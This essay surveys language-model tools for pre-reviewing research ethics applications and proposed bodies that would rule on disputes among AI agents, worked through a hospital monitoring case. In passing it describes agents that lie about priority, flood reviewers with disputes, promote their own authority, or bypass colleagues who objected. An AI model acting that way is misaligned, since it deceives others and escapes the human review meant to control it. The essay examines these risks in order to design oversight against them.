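Language models can check an application before a board sees it. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a prototype that shows researchers in the social sciences and humanities the problems a committee would probably raise. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract ethically relevant information from Japanese research protocols and consent forms. GPT-4o reached 80 per cent agreement on a study's objectives and background and 100 per cent on its design. Both models gave similar output across ten trials, and instructions tailored to the task improved the results.

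These rates measure whether a model finds information, not whether it would approve the same studies as a board. A model could identify a study's design correctly and still misjudge its risks. Newer models may extract information better, but their ethical judgement would still need separate testing.

Many available products have a weaker basis. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites Kwon and colleagues' preliminary review of 42 applications built on ChatGPT. Developers had trained only four specifically for review-board work, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe a board's role, the research it usually reviews and the standard requirements for consent.

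Using several agents may help a little. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) compared how well a team of agents and a single model listed ethical requirements for two AI applications. The team found 81.08 per cent of the expected requirements and the single model found 75.0 per cent. The gap is weak evidence that teams are better, because the comparison covered only two applications. The team also missed almost one requirement in five.

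Other systems, such as ADEPT, described in a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, use AI personas with different ethical outlooks to simulate a committee meeting. According to the post, people rarely see the arguments a committee rejected. In a test, two panels with different members reached the same conclusion by different arguments. Adding personas that emphasised duties and rights changed who voted with whom, and four personas who served on both panels changed their final positions. A board could use such a simulation to look for objections it has missed, but the personas' votes are not evidence of what real patients or nurses would accept.

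*SAMVAD* (Devadiga, Shetty and Agarwal, 2025) describes a simulated Indian court in which language models play the judge, the lawyers on both sides and a bench of adjudicators. The adjudicators deliberate in rounds until they reach a consensus. The paper includes a plan for testing the quality and consistency of their decisions. The system is for legal cases between people, but a similar bench could hear the monitoring agents' arguments. It would need to record each adjudicator's first verdict, since earlier experiments showed that consensus can come from one model giving way to another.

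People disagree mainly about how much influence these tools should have. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports that supporters want models to catch errors and omissions so that people have more time for difficult ethical questions, while critics fear bias, overreliance on the software and commercial boards that put efficiency first. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes a study that found AI could reduce delays, but people still needed to check its output.

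*Chat-IRB* argues that a tool starts to take part in moral deliberation once it provides ethical analyses that may influence a full board. Human involvement could then become nominal. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a consent form lacks a telephone number, but a recommendation to approve a risky study is much harder to check. Boards could limit the tool's influence by having members record their own verdicts before they read its recommendation.

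### Bodies that rule on agents' actions

Proposals for bodies that would rule on agents' actions are less developed. Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, present Caesar, a framework for groups of agents and people. A Caesar agent puts each request through three checks. For example, suppose someone asks a nursing robot in a care home to increase a patient's medicine:

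1. The robot compares the request with its built-in norms. It refuses a harmful dose immediately.
2. If the dose is within safe limits, the robot checks its safety, security and privacy settings, including whether the sender has authority to change a dose.
3. It considers how far to trust the sender, given the sender's role and their past dealings.

If a request fails, a robot with fixed autonomy halts the process until a supervisor comes. A robot with adjustable autonomy can instead raise its own role, for instance from subordinate to peer, and try to resolve the problem.

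Neither response suits the monitoring case. If the process halts, the physician is told nothing, which is the outcome the patient's agent is pursuing. If agents can promote themselves, the compliance agent and the patient's agent might each claim the right to overrule the other. Frasheri and colleagues leave open how a group should combine conflicting ethical views, so Caesar organises the information for a decision but provides no rule for making it.

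They built only a simple traffic simulation, in which five cars crossed an intersection where the lights turned green for a car that claimed priority, such as an ambulance. Each of four scenarios ran 800 times. A car that lied about its priority reached its destination faster on average and delayed the others, including a real priority car. The simulation did not include working versions of Caesar's trust calculations or its safety and security settings. It therefore shows why agents need some defence against false claims, but not that Caesar provides one.

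*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a worldwide registry called ETHOS. It would use a blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter, to store what each agent received, did and produced. Someone who objects to an agent's conduct would file a dispute online. Verifiers chosen for their reputation would check the records, and a program would then enforce the outcome, for example by fining the responsible party or restricting the agent's access to data. The paper describes a conceptual design and reports no working system.

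Chaffer and colleagues give the example of an agent that distributes emergency aid and favours large cities because deliveries there are cheaper. Verified records could show that remote villages received less, but they would not settle how much extra cost a fair distribution justifies. Chaffer and colleagues would let stakeholders vote on standards, with more weight for experts and people with good reputations. This provides a decision rule but also gives power to whoever defines expertise and reputation.

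A permanent shared record is also poorly suited to storing a patient's confidential information. Proposed safeguards include encryption and methods of proving that an agent followed a rule without revealing the underlying data. These would help reviewers check whether a reading was below a limit, but a reviewer who has to judge whether a patient's refusal was confused needs to see the patient's words.

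Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, sets out how an outsider can object to a machine's moral decision. The framework lists five grounds for objecting. A patient whose monitor warned the physician could use them as follows:

| Ground | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The monitor broke a duty of confidentiality |
| Epistemological | The blood-sugar reading was wrong |
| Explainable | Nobody can say why the monitor gave the warning |
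| Empirical | Warnings make patients switch their monitors off |
| Evaluative | No person could step in and overrule the monitor |

Aijaz holds that human decisions must take precedence over the machine's, but the framework sets up no body to hear objections. The person objecting scores the urgency and severity without a fixed standard. Aijaz acknowledges that objections usually come after a product is in use, which may be too late in health care, and that a complaint is harder to pursue when only one person is affected.

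### How the proposals compare with human boards

The table compares a US research ethics board with the two most detailed proposals for agents.

| Feature | Human research board | ETHOS | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A researcher's application | A dispute that someone files | A request to an agent |
| Timing | Before a study, with later checks | After the disputed action | Before the agent acts on the request |
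| Membership | At least five people, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Verifiers with good reputations | The agents and people already involved |
| Independence | Members with conflicts of interest stay out of the review | Several verifiers, so that none dominates | No separate panel |
| Principles | Belmont principles and federal rules | Ethical and legal standards, partly set by votes | Each agent's built-in norms |
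| Decision rule | Majority of members present | Majority for checking data; weighted votes on standards | Left open |
| Reasons | Written reasons for a rejection | Record of inputs, steps and outputs | Log of each check |
| Precedent | Mostly a board's own past cases | Records of past conduct and reputation | Past dealings, which affect trust |
| Appeal | Researcher may respond to the board | Some compliance problems go to human overseers | Left open |
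| Power to stop | Reject, suspend or end a study | Automatic limits on the agent | Refusal, or a halt until a supervisor arrives |
| Who answers for mistakes | The institution promises to follow the rules | Legal entities with compulsory insurance | People or agents traced through the logs |

The most important difference is that a research board approves a plan, under which researchers may then carry out thousands of procedures, while the proposed bodies for agents would mostly deal with particular requests or complaints. An agent body could do both by approving rules for common situations in advance and hearing only the cases that the rules do not settle.

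A log of an agent's actions may not explain the reasons for them. It can show that the monitor received a low reading at two o'clock and sent a warning at five past, but the patient also needs to know why the reading outweighed the refusal. A reviewer who uses an earlier case as precedent needs to know which facts decided it. Otherwise, two disputes may look alike even though one patient was confused and the other was not.

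Human boards are a poor model here because they are weak in both these areas. According to *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, boards share information about new types of research at conferences and by word of mouth, and become more consistent only slowly. The Institute for Progress says that universities often steer researchers towards their own board and leave them without recourse, although federal rules would let them use any board that meets the requirements. A patient with a dispute about a monitor can't look for another board during a possible emergency, so the procedure has to include an appeal.

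### Whether the Belmont principles carry over

The principle of respect for persons applies easily to patients, but agents cannot consent for them. A patient's general consent to "necessary disclosures" would be too vague, because the dispute is about which disclosures are necessary. The consent form should describe realistic cases and state what will happen if the patient later refuses.

Agents cannot always ask the people they affect for consent beforehand. A visitor may mention an illness near a monitoring agent, and an aid agent cannot obtain consent from everyone in a disaster area. To protect people who have not consented, a review body could require the monitoring agent to delete visitors' remarks, and could consult representatives of the communities that need aid.

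Jordan's idea of a member who speaks for AI raises the question of whether software has its own interests. The monitoring dispute does not depend on the answer, because the patient's agent objects on behalf of a person. The review body should hear that objection whether or not the agent has moral standing.

To apply the principle of beneficence, review bodies for agents need to estimate harm differently than research boards do. A research board can ask whether a participant faces more risk than in daily life, but an agent may repeat an action so often that even a rare harm occurs regularly. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a system that takes 10,000 actions a day will cause harm about once a day on average. Many harms can also occur at once, because one faulty update may affect every patient.

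Chaffer and colleagues would classify agents by their autonomy, the complexity of their decisions, their adaptability and their potential impact. Personal assistants would be in the lowest of four tiers and diagnostic systems in the second highest. But a personal assistant that reveals a hospital appointment to an abusive partner could do more harm than a diagnostic system that orders an unnecessary repeat test. A review body should therefore consider the agent's action as well as the type of product.

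Justice concerns who bears the risk. The hospital may save staff time by using monitors, while patients risk their health or privacy. Sicker patients will probably set off more disputes, so with even a small bias towards disclosure, they would lose more privacy than healthier ones. This would be hard to see in any one case, so the review body would need to compare outcomes across groups, just as someone would need to add up the aid agent's deliveries to discover that villages received less.

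### The monitoring case before a board

Suppose a hospital gives the final say to a nurse from outside the treatment team and lets either side appeal once to an ethics consultant. The patient agreed to the arrangement before the monitoring began. The times below are invented.

1. **2.00 pm: referral.** A reading suggests danger, the patient refuses disclosure, and the agents oppose a warning by two to one. Any agent may open a case, so the compliance agent does, and the others cannot block it. The nurse receives the reading, the patient's exact words, the consent form and each agent's separate verdict.
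2. **2.00 to 2.15: interim rule.** The monitor does not tell the physician. It takes a reading every five minutes and asks the patient again. If a reading passes an emergency limit or the patient stops responding, the monitor calls for help without waiting for the nurse.
3. **2.10: new evidence.** A worse reading convinces the hospital's agent that the danger is serious, so two agents now favour a warning. The patient explains the danger correctly and refuses again.
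4. **2.12: decision.** Under the agreed rule, a clear-headed refusal prevails below the emergency limit. The nurse orders the monitor to stay silent, keep taking readings and report any sign of confusion to the nurse. The nurse records the reason in two sentences.
5. **2.13: appeal.** The compliance agent appeals, and the consultant has ten minutes to decide. The interim rule continues until then.

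If the nurse had not answered by 2.15, the monitor would by default have stayed silent if the patient had answered clearly, and warned the physician otherwise. The emergency exception would have remained in force in either case.

In this example, the decision goes against the agents' new majority. The agents had shifted from two to one against a warning to two to one in favour, but the nurse was applying a rule that the patient had accepted, and the shift did not matter by itself. The new reading was relevant, and an even worse one could have triggered the emergency exception.

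Appeals against a warning and appeals against silence need different treatment because nobody can take back a disclosure. If the nurse had ordered a warning, the patient's agent could have appealed, and the warning would have waited for the consultant unless the emergency exception applied. An appeal against silence does not need to suspend the decision, since the monitor can still warn the physician later. This arrangement favours confidentiality, but the limit of one appeal prevents the patient's agent from delaying a warning indefinitely.

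A committee with a patient representative could review the case afterwards. It might decide that the emergency limit was too high or that the nurse should have phoned the patient. It could change the rule for later cases and order compensation, but could not restore the patient's privacy or health.

### Reviewing disputes among 10,000 actions a day

Human review takes many staff hours when agents act often. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and agents dispute 1 per cent of them, people must review 100 disputes a day. At 15 minutes each, that takes 25 hours, so a hospital would need at least four reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If a panel of three heard each case, the work would rise to 75 hours a day.

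Disputes would also have to wait for review. Even if they arrived evenly through the day, one would come every 14.4 minutes, slightly faster than one reviewer can handle them. Real disputes will also arrive in clusters. In the monitoring case, any wait would make a 15-minute review miss its 15-minute deadline.

Triage and precedent could save most of this time. Suppose a program settles 60 of the 100 disputes under standing rules and matches another 25 with earlier decisions. A person confirms each match in three minutes, and the remaining 15 disputes get a full review. People also check a random six of the 60 automatic decisions.

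| Route | Disputes | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmation of precedent | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| Full review | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| Random check of automatic decisions | 6 of the 60 | 15 | 90 |

The total falls from 25 hours to 6.5, but some mistakes escape review. If the program gets 5 per cent of the automatic decisions wrong, it makes three mistakes a day, each with only a one in ten chance of being in the random check. The check has about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake on a given day and about a 90 per cent chance over a week. It is therefore useful for discovering that the program is faulty, but it does little to protect an individual patient. High-stakes disputes, such as those about medical confidentiality, should go straight to a person.

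If all 25 matched disputes relied on one bad precedent, the system would repeat the mistake 25 times in a day, perhaps before anyone had heard an appeal. Reviewers could reduce this risk by giving new precedents an expiry date and checking their first few uses in full. Three-minute confirmations also encourage people to agree with the program, which is the over-reliance that critics of AI-assisted review fear.

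Agents can also manipulate the workload. An agent that disputed everything could raise the dispute rate from 1 to 5 per cent and the review work to 125 hours a day. Wrong actions that no agent disputes are harder to notice. If even 0.5 per cent of the 9,900 undisputed actions were wrong, about 50 wrong actions a day would go unreported. Agents built on similar models are especially likely to miss the same problem, so reviewers should also sample undisputed actions.

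### Whether copies of one model can form a panel

A panel of language models could hear all 100 disputes without 25 hours of human work. The obvious objection is that copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Suppose three members judge 1,000 cases and each is right 90 per cent of the time:

| Panel | Unanimous decisions | Wrong unanimous decisions | Wrong majority decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
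| Fully independent members | 730 | 1 | 28 |
| Copies that always agree | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Unanimity is therefore strong evidence only if the members judge independently. Real copies of a model would fall somewhere between the two rows, since the same model can reach different verdicts on the same case. Their disagreement may show that a case is close, but it will not reveal a mistake that all the copies tend to make.

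One way to address errors shared by the members is to give them different roles. The ADEPT results suggest that this can bring new arguments into a discussion and change some votes. But a model acting as a nurse still has the same training, and it may describe what it expects a nurse to think, so the members' errors can still be correlated.

Using models from different companies is a better but incomplete reply. Machidon and colleagues found that leading models from three companies gave more similar moral reasons than people did. A hospital could measure the problem by giving each model test cases with planted faults and checking whether the models miss the same ones. If they do, another model would add cost but little protection. Northeastern University's guide recommends auditing human committees with test cases, which would work at least as well for software.

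Defenders of panels made up of copies can also point out that human board members influence one another and often share a profession and an employer. This is a reason to recruit outsiders to human boards, not to accept copies. Independence can also mean freedom from the interests of the parties. Three copies with no connection to the hospital might judge more impartially than three of its employees, even though the copies shared every blind spot. A panel needs both kinds of independence, and a hospital is unlikely to get both by running its own panel on the same model as its agents.

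Reputation scores could make this worse. Chaffer and colleagues would approve data by majority consensus and reward consistently accurate verifiers. That is reasonable for timestamps, which people can check. But if a panel treated the majority's moral verdict as accurate, it would penalise dissenters, and members would learn to vote with the majority. If a copy dissents on an irreversible decision, such as warning the physician, the case should go to a person.

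### The power to stop an agent and responsibility for mistakes

A panel's ruling matters only if the agents cannot ignore it. In the simulated consultancies, agents bypassed colleagues who objected. A technical control could prevent this, for example by blocking the monitor from contacting the physician unless the nurse gives a release or the emergency exception applies. The panel also needs the power to order a warning as well as to stop one.

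A review body's mistakes matter more when it has more power. ETHOS would enforce decisions automatically, which Chaffer and colleagues expect to eliminate delays. But a short delay is useful when a ruling might be wrong and its effects are permanent. Automatic enforcement is therefore better suited to temporarily limiting an agent's access than to releasing confidential information.

Jordan asks whether the researcher, the institution's responsible official or the review board should be accountable when an autonomous system does harm, and leaves the question to future legal and ethical research. Frasheri and colleagues describe a dispute over whether agents themselves should be held accountable. Opponents fear that developers would use agents as scapegoats, while supporters reply that agents learn during use and may act in ways that no developer could predict. Logs help with both concerns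 because reviewers can use them to find out whether a false message, a bad setting or a faulty sensor led to the decision. However, an agent has no money to compensate a patient, and it loses nothing if it is reprimanded.

Chaffer and colleagues propose legal entities for AI agents, with limited liability and compulsory insurance. Insurance could pay for an injury even if nobody proved which line of code caused it. But limited liability might let a company put its riskiest agents into an entity with few assets, so the required insurance would have to be large enough to cover the harm.

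For the monitor, the hospital could be responsible for the disclosure rule and for having enough reviewers, while the manufacturer could be responsible for faulty software. The nurse should be responsible only for the decision made on the record available at the time. Otherwise the hospital could give one nurse 100 disputes a day and blame the nurse for whatever went wrong. An injured patient should be able to claim compensation from the hospital first, and the hospital should then have to recover the money from the manufacturer itself.
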